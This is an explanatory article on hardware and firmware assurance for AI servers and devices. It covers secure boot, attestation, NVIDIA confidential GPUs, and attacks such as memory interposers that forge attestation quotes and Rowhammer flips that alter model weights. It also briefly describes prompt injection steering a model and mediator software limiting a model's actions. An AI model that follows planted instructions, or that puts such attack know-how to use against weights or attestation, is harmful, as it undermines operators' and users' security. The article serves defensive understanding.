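# Hardware and firmware assurance for AI devices and accelerators

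## What an AI machine consists of and what hardware assurance claims

Hardware and firmware assurance is the part of computer security concerned with whether a machine's chips are genuine, whether the code built into them (the firmware) is the code their makers issued, and who can change either. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in place when the power goes off.

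Most of the field's tools come from ordinary PCs and servers. AI models add something new to protect, the weights. These are the learned numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what the model computes, so anyone who alters them alters the model. AI also raises a question that PC makers rarely had to face, which is how much anyone can know about what a model will do once an operator can prove that every chip, piece of firmware and weight is the intended one.

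### One request through a server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a current large AI server. The company lists eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel Xeon main processors with 2 TB of separate memory, eight ConnectX-8 network cards and two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs). A GPU is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A DPU is a network card with its own processor, which can filter traffic independently of the server. The GPUs' memory, 2.3 TB in all, holds the weights of the running model.

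A user's question reaches such a machine as packets at a network card, which copies them into main memory and alerts the main processor. A program running on that processor decrypts the message, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and puts the numbers in a buffer. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, gives the GPU the buffer's address. The GPU fetches the numbers, runs them through the weights, exchanges partial results with the other GPUs over dedicated switch chips, and writes back the answer one token at a time. The main processor turns the tokens into text, and the network card sends it out. The machine loaded the weights earlier from a solid-state drive or a storage server.

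The management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's board that plays no part in handling users' questions. Administrators use it to run the machine remotely, even when no operating system is running. On the related DGX B200, it has its own network port, according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*. Administrators can also install new firmware through the BMC's network interface with a set of commands called Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*. The BMC can therefore be used to replace the code of parts that handle users' questions.

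An AI machine contains a lot of such code. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*, for an older pair of models, covers the BMC, the main processor's boot code, the GPUs and the switches between them, the switches and signal repeaters on PCI Express (the internal wiring that joins cards to the processor), Ethernet cards, solid-state drives from three makers, six power supplies and a security chip. Updating the half of the machine that holds the main processors part by part takes about 85 minutes, including nearly 25 for the BMC.

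A network card can have a hardware path to the GPU memory that holds the model's weights. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* describes a direct path over PCI Express between a GPU and another device, such as a network interface or a storage adapter. With the driver module in NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, certain network adapters can read and write GPU memory directly, which saves the time of copying data through main memory.

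| Part | Runs firmware | Path to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes | Holds them while the model runs |
| Main processor | Yes (boot code) | Loads them and controls the GPU through the driver |
| Network card or DPU | Yes | Direct access to GPU memory where the operator enables it |
| Solid-state drive | Yes | Holds the stored copy |
| PCI Express switch | Yes | Carries them in transit |
| Management controller | Yes | Can replace other parts' firmware; any direct access depends on the board's design |
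| Power supply | Often | None to the memory |

### The same journey in a small device

In a doorbell camera that recognises faces, the "request" is a video frame. The image sensor's interface writes the frame into memory, a neural processor (a small accelerator) applies the model's weights to it, an ordinary processor core acts on the result, and a Wi-Fi chip sends the owner an alert. Most of these units are on a single chip and usually share one memory, which holds the weights, the video frames, the operating system and the Wi-Fi password.

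Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, studied an embedded chip of this general kind, with four Arm processor cores, programmable logic and two engines that only move data. They point out that accelerators on such chips access memory independently of the processor. A device like the doorbell also has firmware in its boot code, radio and flash storage, which may have its own controller. It usually has no BMC. Updates come over the network or through a physical port, which anyone who unscrews the doorbell from the wall can reach. According to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, two of the main differences between such a device and a model in a data centre are that people can physically access the device and that, when disconnected, it cannot wait for a remote service to detect an attack or withdraw a key.

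### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write a computer's memory without the main processor copying every byte. The processor gives the device an address and a length, and the device does the transfer itself. Every fast network card, drive and GPU depends on DMA. However, a device with faulty or malicious firmware can use it to read or overwrite memory unrelated to its job.

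The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) is designed to prevent this. The operating system gives each device a private range of addresses and a table that maps them to physical locations and records whether the device may read or write there. *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025) describes the sequence on AMD's processors. The IOMMU intercepts the access, identifies the device's protection domain, and uses that domain's tables to determine whether the access may proceed and which physical location it reaches. For example, a network card's table might cover only four pages of packet buffers. If the card's firmware tries to write to a page where weights are waiting to go to the GPU, the write fails because the table has no entry for that page.

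The lookups take time, so the unit keeps recent ones in a small cache. The cache that Costa and colleagues measured on their board held 64 entries, and when several devices competed for it, small transfers took up to 1.79 times as long.

An IOMMU enforces only the limits set in its tables, so if a careless driver maps too much memory to a device, the device can access all of it. The IOMMU also does not check the content of transfers, so a drive with permission to fill the weight buffer can fill it with the wrong numbers. It protects main memory, but a transfer between a network card and a GPU may bypass it and go directly from one to the other, depending on how the operator configures the PCI Express switches.

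### From power-on to a signed report

The IOMMU does nothing until firmware turns it on, so the machine is most vulnerable just after power-on. Secure boot protects this period with two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given file, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

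*The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation* (Gupta, 2025), a talk from the memory maker Micron, describes how secure boot usually works. The first code to run sits in read-only memory, so nobody can rewrite it. One option is to store a hash of the maker's public key in hardware fuses so that an attacker cannot substitute another key. The first code checks the next stage's signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. Each stage checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system's loader.

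The root of trust is the unchangeable start of the chain. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft NIST standard, explains that the name reflects the need for everyone to trust this part, because no other part can detect its misbehaviour. The chain still has weak points. Regenscheid warns that a thief with the maker's private key can sign anything. A well-timed disturbance of the voltage or clock can also make the processor malfunction during a check, and Gupta recommends detectors for such glitches.

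Measured boot keeps a record and stops nothing. Before each stage runs, the stage before it takes its hash and folds it into a running value m:

m ← H(m ‖ H(code))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The final m depends on every stage and on their order. Because H cannot be reversed, code that starts later cannot reset m to the value that approved code would have produced. Many machines store m in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that also stores keys.

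Old firmware with a known vulnerability still carries its maker's valid signature, so an attacker could install it and exploit the vulnerability. Rollback protection prevents this by checking the firmware's version number. Gupta stores the lowest acceptable version in fuses, and the device refuses anything older. The device can burn more fuses to raise this minimum but can never lower it. Rollback protection also blocks owners who have a good reason to return to an earlier release, so some designs allow a rollback only under certain conditions, such as a person being physically present at the machine.

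Attestation conveys the result of all this to someone outside who cannot inspect the machine. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes the general process. The device holds a unique key pair, for which its maker issues a certificate. The device signs claims about itself, such as the measurements from its last start, and sends the claims and certificate to a verifier, which compares them with a policy. GPUs use their own protocols, which have more steps. The verifier must also be able to grant or withhold something, such as a decryption key or network access, because writing the result to a log that nobody reads does not improve security.

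False alarms are also a problem. Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad attestation signal can lead an operator to wrongly condemn hardware worth millions, and in a large AI cluster almost every part has to work for the whole to run. An operator who has seen many false failures will also be tempted to ignore the next failure report.

### NIST SP 800-193: protect, detect, recover

The best-known public guidance on firmware is NIST Special Publication 800-193, finalised in May 2018. It sets three aims. Protection keeps out unauthorised changes, chiefly by requiring signed updates. Detection finds changes that got in anyway. Recovery restores firmware and its essential settings to a sound state. *Signed Recovery*, a page from a guide to PC firmware, matches each aim to existing mechanisms: signed update packages and Intel's BIOS Guard for protection, Intel's Boot Guard for detection, and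 a signature-checking routine in the open firmware code EDK II for recovery. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, builds on the same three aims.

Regenscheid's draft distinguishes authentic updates from authorised ones. An update is authentic if it comes unaltered from the maker, and authorised if the machine's owner has agreed to install it. The draft also grades a whole machine as "Protected" if every critical part meets the rules for protection, "Recoverable" if every critical part can detect corruption and undo it, and "Resilient" if every critical part meets both requirements. A single unprotected part that the machine needs in order to start is enough to lose these grades. A part too simple to check itself may rely on another part to do so. An automatic recovery routine may reinstall the version that the attacker has just broken, which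 the attacker can then break again.

The draft's entry on GPUs is dated, describing them as the part that drives a person's screen and as a possible starting point for attacks elsewhere. Its scope matters more here. It covers the platform, meaning the hardware and firmware needed to start a machine and load the operating system, but not applications or the data that the operating system handles. Model weights are stored as such data, so a server could follow all of the guidance and still load a model that has been tampered with.

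### Limiting, fixing, filtering

Alongside these checks, designers can reduce what there is to attack. The doorbell camera will do as an example.

Limiting reachable functions means removing or disabling interfaces, commands and services that someone outside the device, or software running on it, could invoke. For example, the camera's engineers used a remote login service during development. If the maker leaves that service out of the product, attackers can't get in by guessing its password. Any faults in the video service remain, because the product still includes that service.

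Firmware is fixed in the strict sense if it cannot change at all after manufacture, which also means its bugs can never be corrected. It is fixed in a looser sense if it can change only through updates signed by an authorised party. The camera has both kinds. Its first boot code is in read-only memory, while its main firmware accepts only updates signed by the maker.

Filtering network access means letting the device communicate only with certain destinations. The household router might have an allow-list that lets the camera contact only the maker's update server and the service that sends alerts to the owner's phone. An intruder who controlled the camera could then no longer send video to his own server. He might still hide data in traffic to a permitted address, because the allow-list doesn't restrict what the traffic contains.

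### What an assurance claim contains

A usable assurance claim states a property, the evidence for it, and the assumptions under which the evidence supports it. A claim like "this camera is secure" is too vague to check. Claims tend to fail because of their assumptions, which usually get the least attention.

A flaw disclosed in December 2025 shows how an assurance claim can fail when its assumption is false. The firmware on certain PC motherboards indicated that DMA protection was active from the start. The claimed property was that no plugged-in card could read or alter main memory before the operating system took over. The evidence was the firmware's own status indication, which was assumed to match the hardware's real state. *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates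 the repair of security flaws, disclosed that the firmware had failed to set up the IOMMU. An attacker with physical access and a malicious card could read memory or tamper with the start-up, and any check that consulted only the status indication would have passed these boards. Two researchers at the games company Riot Games found the flaw, which affected boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. Gigabyte rated the danger as medium. The makers began to issue fixes, and ASUS also told users to change a setting.

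Attestation has the same three parts. The property is that a particular device started with particular firmware. The evidence is the signed report. The assumptions are that the key never left the chip, that the maker certified only genuine chips, that the root of trust works, and that nothing has changed since. Microsoft addresses the last assumption by treating access to keys and weights as a lease that lapses when fresh evidence stops matching the approved state.

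A matching hash identifies the code that is running but does not show that the code is trustworthy. Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when it leads to something like an audit, and that an unexplained hash gives no protection against a state that forces a cloud company to install a doctored build. It proposes a public log of every build as a partial remedy. The log does not guarantee that anyone reads the code, but it stops an operator from installing a bad version and hiding it afterwards.

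### Integrity and behaviour

A model's output can be written as f(θ, x), where f is the program that runs the model, θ is its weights and x is the input. The input includes everything else that affects the result, such as the user's text, any documents the system looks up, and any random numbers used in choosing the output. Integrity is the claim that the machine computes f(θ, x) with the intended f and θ. A behavioural claim is that f(θ, x) is acceptable for every x that will occur in use. Integrity therefore concerns which function the machine computes, and does not cover whether that function's outputs are acceptable.

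A toy model makes the gap concrete. A camera at a depot gate measures each vehicle's length and height in metres, and the gate should open for delivery vans only. The model computes

score = θ₁ × length + θ₂ × height − θ₃

and opens the gate if the score is above zero. Its weights are 1, 2 and 10. A van 6 metres long and 2.7 high scores 1.4, and the gate opens. A car of 4.5 by 1.5 metres scores −2.5, and it stays shut. Now the same car arrives with a trailer, 9 metres long in all. The score is 2 and the gate opens. Secure boot succeeded that morning, the attestation is truthful and the weights match their published hash to the last bit. The machine computed exactly the intended function, and the intended function is wrong about trailers.

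Integrity still rules out many failures. If an intruder changes θ₃ from 10 to 6, the plain car scores 1.5 and gets in, but a check of the weights would expose the change. A model can also lack integrity and still answer correctly. If someone replaces the weights with 0, 1 and 2, the gate opens for anything taller than 2 metres, and the model gives the right answer for all three vehicles even though it fails every integrity check.

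Integrity is useful when there is separate evidence about behaviour. If testers establish that f(θ, x) is acceptable for every relevant x, and the machine provably computes f(θ, x), then the machine's outputs are acceptable. Without the second step, the test results may not apply to the machine. Testers can complete the first step for the gate, because lengths up to 20 metres and heights up to 5 metres, in whole centimetres, give a million combinations, and a laptop can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens, so testers can only sample them, which at best yields a statistical bound under assumptions about future inputs.

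Some inputs come from attackers looking for ones that make the model misbehave. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. The attack changes neither the weights nor the firmware. Microsoft advises operators to assume that this will happen, and notes that a signature on a retrieved document proves where it came from but not that it is safe for a model to read. Microsoft sells both protected memory and attestation, and it states that the combination "does not constrain a steered model's actions through authorized interfaces." Trusted Computing Group is less precise when it writes that customers expect proof that machines are "genuine and behaving correctly". Attestation can support the claim that a machine is genuine, but it can support the claim that the machine is behaving correctly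 only if "correctly" means that the approved software is running.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lai and Spring accept that inputs crafted to fool a model remain a problem after ordinary security work is done. But they argue that such inputs matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants different outputs can get them by breaking into the server, using well-practised methods. This is persuasive as advice on what to repair first, but it does not shrink the gap, because the failure of the car with the trailer did not involve an attacker.

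Putting a simpler program after the model can give a guarantee for every input without requiring anyone to understand the model. Microsoft recommends a mediator, g, which is separate, ordinary software that treats the model's output as a recommendation and carries it out only if the action is on an allow-list and within set limits. If g can produce only permitted actions, then g(f(θ, x)) is a permitted action for every x, whatever f and θ are. At the depot, g might keep the gate closed at night. The guarantee is narrow, since the car with the trailer still gets in at noon, and Microsoft concedes that a permitted action may be unsafe. It also requires that nobody has altered g and that the model cannot act without going through it. These are claims about a small, fixed program and a machine's wiring, which secure boot, attestation and network filters can support.

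## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: proving what an accelerator is running

A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider puts its model's weights and its users' text on machines the provider controls. The provider's administrators can normally read the memory of those machines and install new firmware on them. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features designed to prevent this and to let the customer check remotely that the features are on. NVIDIA first offered it on its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and continued it on Blackwell, which includes the B200.

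The GPU can't do this alone. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer with encrypted memory. The main processor encrypts that memory with a key that the provider's software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both are trusted execution environments, protected areas that should keep even the physical machine's owner and operating system from reading or altering their contents. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPU.

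The design assumes a hostile provider. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a provider might do: take over the boot firmware and operating system, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, attack through the management controller, install different GPU firmware, or pull the GPU out of its slot. The design cannot stop a provider from switching the machine off, and NVIDIA promises no protection against someone who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside.

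### From a fused key to the ready state

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the GPU proves what it is. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest by modifying the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, recording what passed between the software and an H100, and comparing the results with the company's patents.

The process begins at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one small security processor on the GPU can read the fused key.

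After an administrator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU, the chip goes through secure boot and accepts only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from a fused secret s and measurements m of certain pieces of firmware. In outline:

attestation key = K(s, m)

K is a function that nobody can compute without s. Since m is one of its inputs, changing the measured firmware changes the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports, so anyone can trace a report back to NVIDIA through a chain of signatures.

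The GPU and the driver in the confidential virtual machine also need to communicate privately. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard method that lets two parties agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper sees every message. The keys that later encrypt the traffic all come from this secret.

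The customer's verifier, a program inside the confidential virtual machine, then does the following:

1. It collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the root with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root.
2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
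3. It requests the report and checks its signature. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the driver and firmware versions.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for those versions and compares the records with them. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

If everything matches, the customer can move the GPU to the ready state. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), the driver accepts no work until either the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. Because a user can set the bit by hand, a GPU may be doing work without having passed the checks. In a developer mode that leaves performance counters open, the bit is set from the start, even though the GPU fails attestation. A customer should therefore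 rely on the verified report and ignore the bit.

NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the revocation service and the expected values, so a successful check shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip started with firmware that NVIDIA released. Outsiders can't easily look for faults in that firmware, because most of it is closed.

### Where the weights come in

The 64 records describe the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the customer's application or model. The driver blocks the customer's programs until the GPU is ready, and those programs load the weights, so the GPU has no weights to measure when the verifier first requests a report. A GPU about to run a hospital's approved model would return the same measurements as one about to run a tampered copy of it.

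The main processor's trusted environment has to cover the rest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on an Intel server. The customer receives the GPU's report together with a TDX quote, Intel's name for a signed report on the software the virtual machine started with. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise advise customers to attest both the virtual machine and the GPU.

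Even the quote covers the weights only if the customer arranges it. One way is to include a small loading program and the expected hash of the weights in the virtual machine's measured start-up image. The loader hashes the file it receives and stops if the result differs. A valid quote then shows that the virtual machine ran this loader, which would have rejected any other weights. If the virtual machine instead downloads whatever file is at some address without checking it, the quote will be the same for any weights.

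In the notation f(θ, x), the GPU's report covers part of the machinery that computes f, the quote covers the software part, and the loader's check covers θ. These checks concern only integrity, so the hospital still needs separate evidence about the model's answers. The loader also checks θ only once, at start-up, so a later memory error could change θ without changing any report.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

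After attestation, data still has to cross wires that the provider could tap. The GPU normally can't access the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so transfers go through a bounce buffer in ordinary shared memory. To load weights, the virtual machine encrypts a block of them and places it in the buffer. An engine on the GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

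The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each block, and an altered block fails the tag check. Both ends count the messages, and the count feeds into the encryption. If the provider records a block and sends it again, the counts no longer agree and the GPU rejects it. The count also makes identical messages look different once encrypted, which matters for the attacks on main memory described below.

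Confidential mode also limits what the provider can reach on the GPU. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB window that gives the host access to an H100's control registers, four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to about 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, with it on. NVIDIA does not publish what those 1,042 locations do, so outsiders can't confirm that they are harmless. The mode also disables the chip's debugging port and leaves the management controller with little more than basic health data about the GPU. GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between a network card and GPU memory, does not work in this mode.

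Both generations encrypt traffic over PCI Express using a bounce buffer. Blackwell can also encrypt the link itself in hardware, which removes the need for the buffer but requires a compatible processor, firmware and driver. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still supported only the bounce buffer on both generations, and that the first Linux support for encrypted links arrived in February 2026.

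The generations differ more on NVLink, the connection over which GPUs exchange partial results when a model is too large for one of them. Hopper can assign eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but it leaves their NVLink traffic unencrypted, for performance reasons according to NVIDIA. An attacker who could tap the links inside the server could read or change that traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. Encryption hardware that runs at close to the link's full speed makes this possible, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, while Asad and Grunseid tested eight together in work published in June 2026.

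Sources disagree on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it, though they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid also say that data in a B200's memory is encrypted. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, says that the GPU's memory stays unencrypted and that encryption covers processor memory, PCI Express and, from Blackwell on, NVLink.

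NVIDIA's documentation mostly supports Tinfoil. The white paper describes encryption on the paths into and out of the GPU, with the data decrypted once it reaches the GPU's protected memory. It also mentions, without explanation, keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests the opposite. The August 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory is external to the GPU. The B200's entry does not mention it. The H100 and B200 therefore probably hold weights unencrypted and rely on access controls and the sealed package to protect them, though for the B200 this is an inference from incomplete documentation.

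| Path | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU, over PCI Express | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | The same, with hardware link encryption to follow on compatible systems |
| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| The GPU's own memory | Unencrypted | Probably unencrypted, though NVIDIA is not explicit |

### What it costs in speed

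Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B, a small language model, on a rented H100 using vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once or longer inputs, because the fixed overhead of each step was then a smaller share of the work.

The researchers also ran the model without a GPU. On a single Intel processor, with inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 128, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. SGX, an older Intel environment that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine, reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2%. With two processors working together, the TDX overhead was 12% to 24%. The confidential GPU was much faster, but it cost up to twice as much per token for small batches. The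 processor's cost advantage was gone by a batch size of 128. Intel provided hardware and feedback for the study.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s. They compared each confidential run with an ordinary run on the same GPUs and disks. The results depend heavily on the software and the kind of work. Most of the tests below used SGLang, another program for serving models.

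| Model and work | Settings | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering | 1 GPU, standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, answering | 1 GPU, no overlap between successive steps, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, answering | 1 GPU, modified SGLang, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), answering | 8 GPUs, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
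| The same model and settings | 4 GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 GPUs, 1,024 tokens in and only 256 out | 14.4% |
| A 41-billion-weight model, training | 8 GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |

The main cause of the slowdown on a single GPU is the encrypted command path. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends work to the GPU. With vLLM, this happens about 185 times for each step of Qwen3.5-9B, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured an added 2.28 milliseconds on a step that ordinarily takes 4.51 milliseconds. Sending many commands together removes most of this delay.

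Qwen3-8B lost so much performance for a related reason. SGLang normally copies each finished token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, and moving the copy to a background task fixed this. Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. In MiniMax-M2.7, this encryption slows reading the prompt far more than writing the answer, so requests with short answers are affected most.

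NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" on Blackwell from its own evaluation of Qwen 3.5 on SGLang. The results in the table support this for a well-tuned system, but a customer who turns on confidential mode with standard software could lose a third of the machine's output. Asad and Grunseid assumed the mode was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

### What leaked on the H100

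Gu and colleagues examined the security of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Their test machine had an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and passed one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They identified six types of path by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked at what a hostile host could see or change on each.

The contents of the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata was readable. A host could use this metadata to track which operations were in progress. The host could also alter the pointers that mark the next command, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but it could not write new ones. On a related path, the time a memory transfer took revealed whether it was large or small. Memory fault reports revealed only that a fault had occurred, which the researchers rated as a low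 risk.

The path that wipes GPU memory had a different weakness. The driver signs its wipe commands, so the host can't forge them, but it doesn't encrypt them. The signal that reports a wipe as finished is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it. Gu and colleagues found similar unprotected signals in the channel that sets up shared processor and GPU memory, although signatures on the commands should stop the GPU from running altered ones.

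Weights and users' text travel mainly through the data path of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs. The path's key components are closed, and Gu and colleagues marked its security as unknown. They could see which encryption keys CUDA requested and inferred from them how it probably protects the data. The findings are fairly reassuring about the paths that outsiders could inspect, where the leaks were mostly of bookkeeping data and timing, but they don't establish whether the CUDA path, which matters most to a model's owner, is secure. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data and making the timing more uniform. They did not test these paths on Blackwell.

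### Attacks on the processor's memory

The GPU's protection depends on the main processor, which runs the confidential virtual machine. That virtual machine holds the weights before they go to the GPU, shares the encryption keys with it and has full authority to configure it. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's confidential-computing environments.

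Several attacks published in 2025 exploited the way these processors encrypt main memory. The processor scrambles each block using a secret key and the block's address, roughly

c = E(key, address, data)

and there is no message count as there is on the link to the GPU. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same scrambled value c crosses the wires twice. Someone recording the wires can't read the data directly, but can see when a value repeats, and repeated values can give away a secret if the observer knows what the program is doing.

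The attackers recorded or redirected this traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of parts to redirect memory accesses on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observed DDR4 traffic and recovered an SGX attestation key. In October 2025, TEE.fail, from a team that included some of the same researchers, extended the approach to the DDR5 memory in current servers for less than $1,000. It recovered attestation keys from Intel machines and used them to forge TDX quotes that passed verification.

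TEE.fail also shows that forged quotes undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode. The GPU's report describes only the GPU, so the customer relies on the quote to know that they are connected to a protected virtual machine. With a forged quote, a provider can run the customer's work in an ordinary virtual machine and read everything, while the GPU's report remains genuine.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said that it planned no fix. This conflicts with NVIDIA's white paper, in which Nertney and Mandakolathur count basic physical attacks as in scope and state the goal that interposers on PCI Express and DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA's own encryption covers PCI Express, but the company depends on Intel and AMD to protect DDR memory, and neither promises that protection against interposers. The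 gap is serious because a cloud provider, the party that confidential computing is supposed to keep out, has unlimited physical access to its own servers.

Some attacks need no physical access. AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. In *RMPocalypse* (2025), Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich showed that the processor did not fully protect this table while setting it up, so a malicious host could corrupt it and then access memory that should have been off limits. AMD issued firmware fixes. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported another weakness in AMD's server processors in 2026. A firmware fix protects customers only if their verifiers also reject reports from processors running the older version.

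### How one stolen key affects machines nobody touched

A remote verifier receives only a signed file and can't inspect the machine. Someone who has extracted the attestation key from one chip can write the approved measurements into a file, sign it and pass every check. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key on their own premises with no time limit, and then use the key to make a different, unprotected machine pass verification.

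Other machines' keys remain secret, and their reports remain true. But a customer who accepts a report from any genuine chip can no longer tell whether it came from a protected machine or from the thief. Suppose that 1,000 hosts offer confidential GPUs, that 900 are honest, and that the other 100 would read their customers' data if they could. If no key has leaked, only the 900 can produce valid reports, so a valid report shows that the host is honest. If 20 of the dishonest hosts get a stolen key, customers see 920 valid reports, 20 of them false. Customers can't tell which ones are false, so they have to allow about a 2% chance that any valid report is, even one from an honest host.

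The maker can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. Reading the memory wires leaves no trace in the measurements, and a careful thief would use the key sparingly. Any scheme that relies on attestation to certify a model's test results has the same weakness.

A customer can also accept reports only from a list of chips that someone has inspected in a particular building. A key stolen from a chip elsewhere then fails the check. This doesn't help if the building's staff attack a chip on the list, so the customer has to trust the staff and the building's physical security.

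## Errors induced in GPU memory: a model altered after it was checked

Checking a model's weights as they load does not protect them afterwards. The weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks, and since 2025 researchers have shown that one program can alter another's data there without write permission. The technique, Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness in memory chips, so it works even when all the firmware is genuine.

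### How Rowhammer flips a bit

DRAM, the usual kind of memory chip, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Because the charge leaks, the chip regularly refreshes every row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured a refresh cycle of about 23 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU.

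Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program opens one row thousands of times before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The weakest cell that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 openings. The GPU checks permissions on the addresses a program requests, so it doesn't block the attacking program, which only reads its own memory.

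Rowhammer became public in 2014 as a problem with PC memory. Chip makers responded by adding a circuit that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a limited number of rows, apparently 16 in each section (or bank) of the A6000's memory, so attackers also open decoy rows to keep it from tracking the ones used in the attack.

### One bit in a 16-bit weight

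The damage depends on which bit flips. FP16, a common format for weights, uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 (01110 in binary) and m = 0. If the first bit of e flips, e becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times too large. The weight then dominates every sum it enters, and later layers take the results as input.

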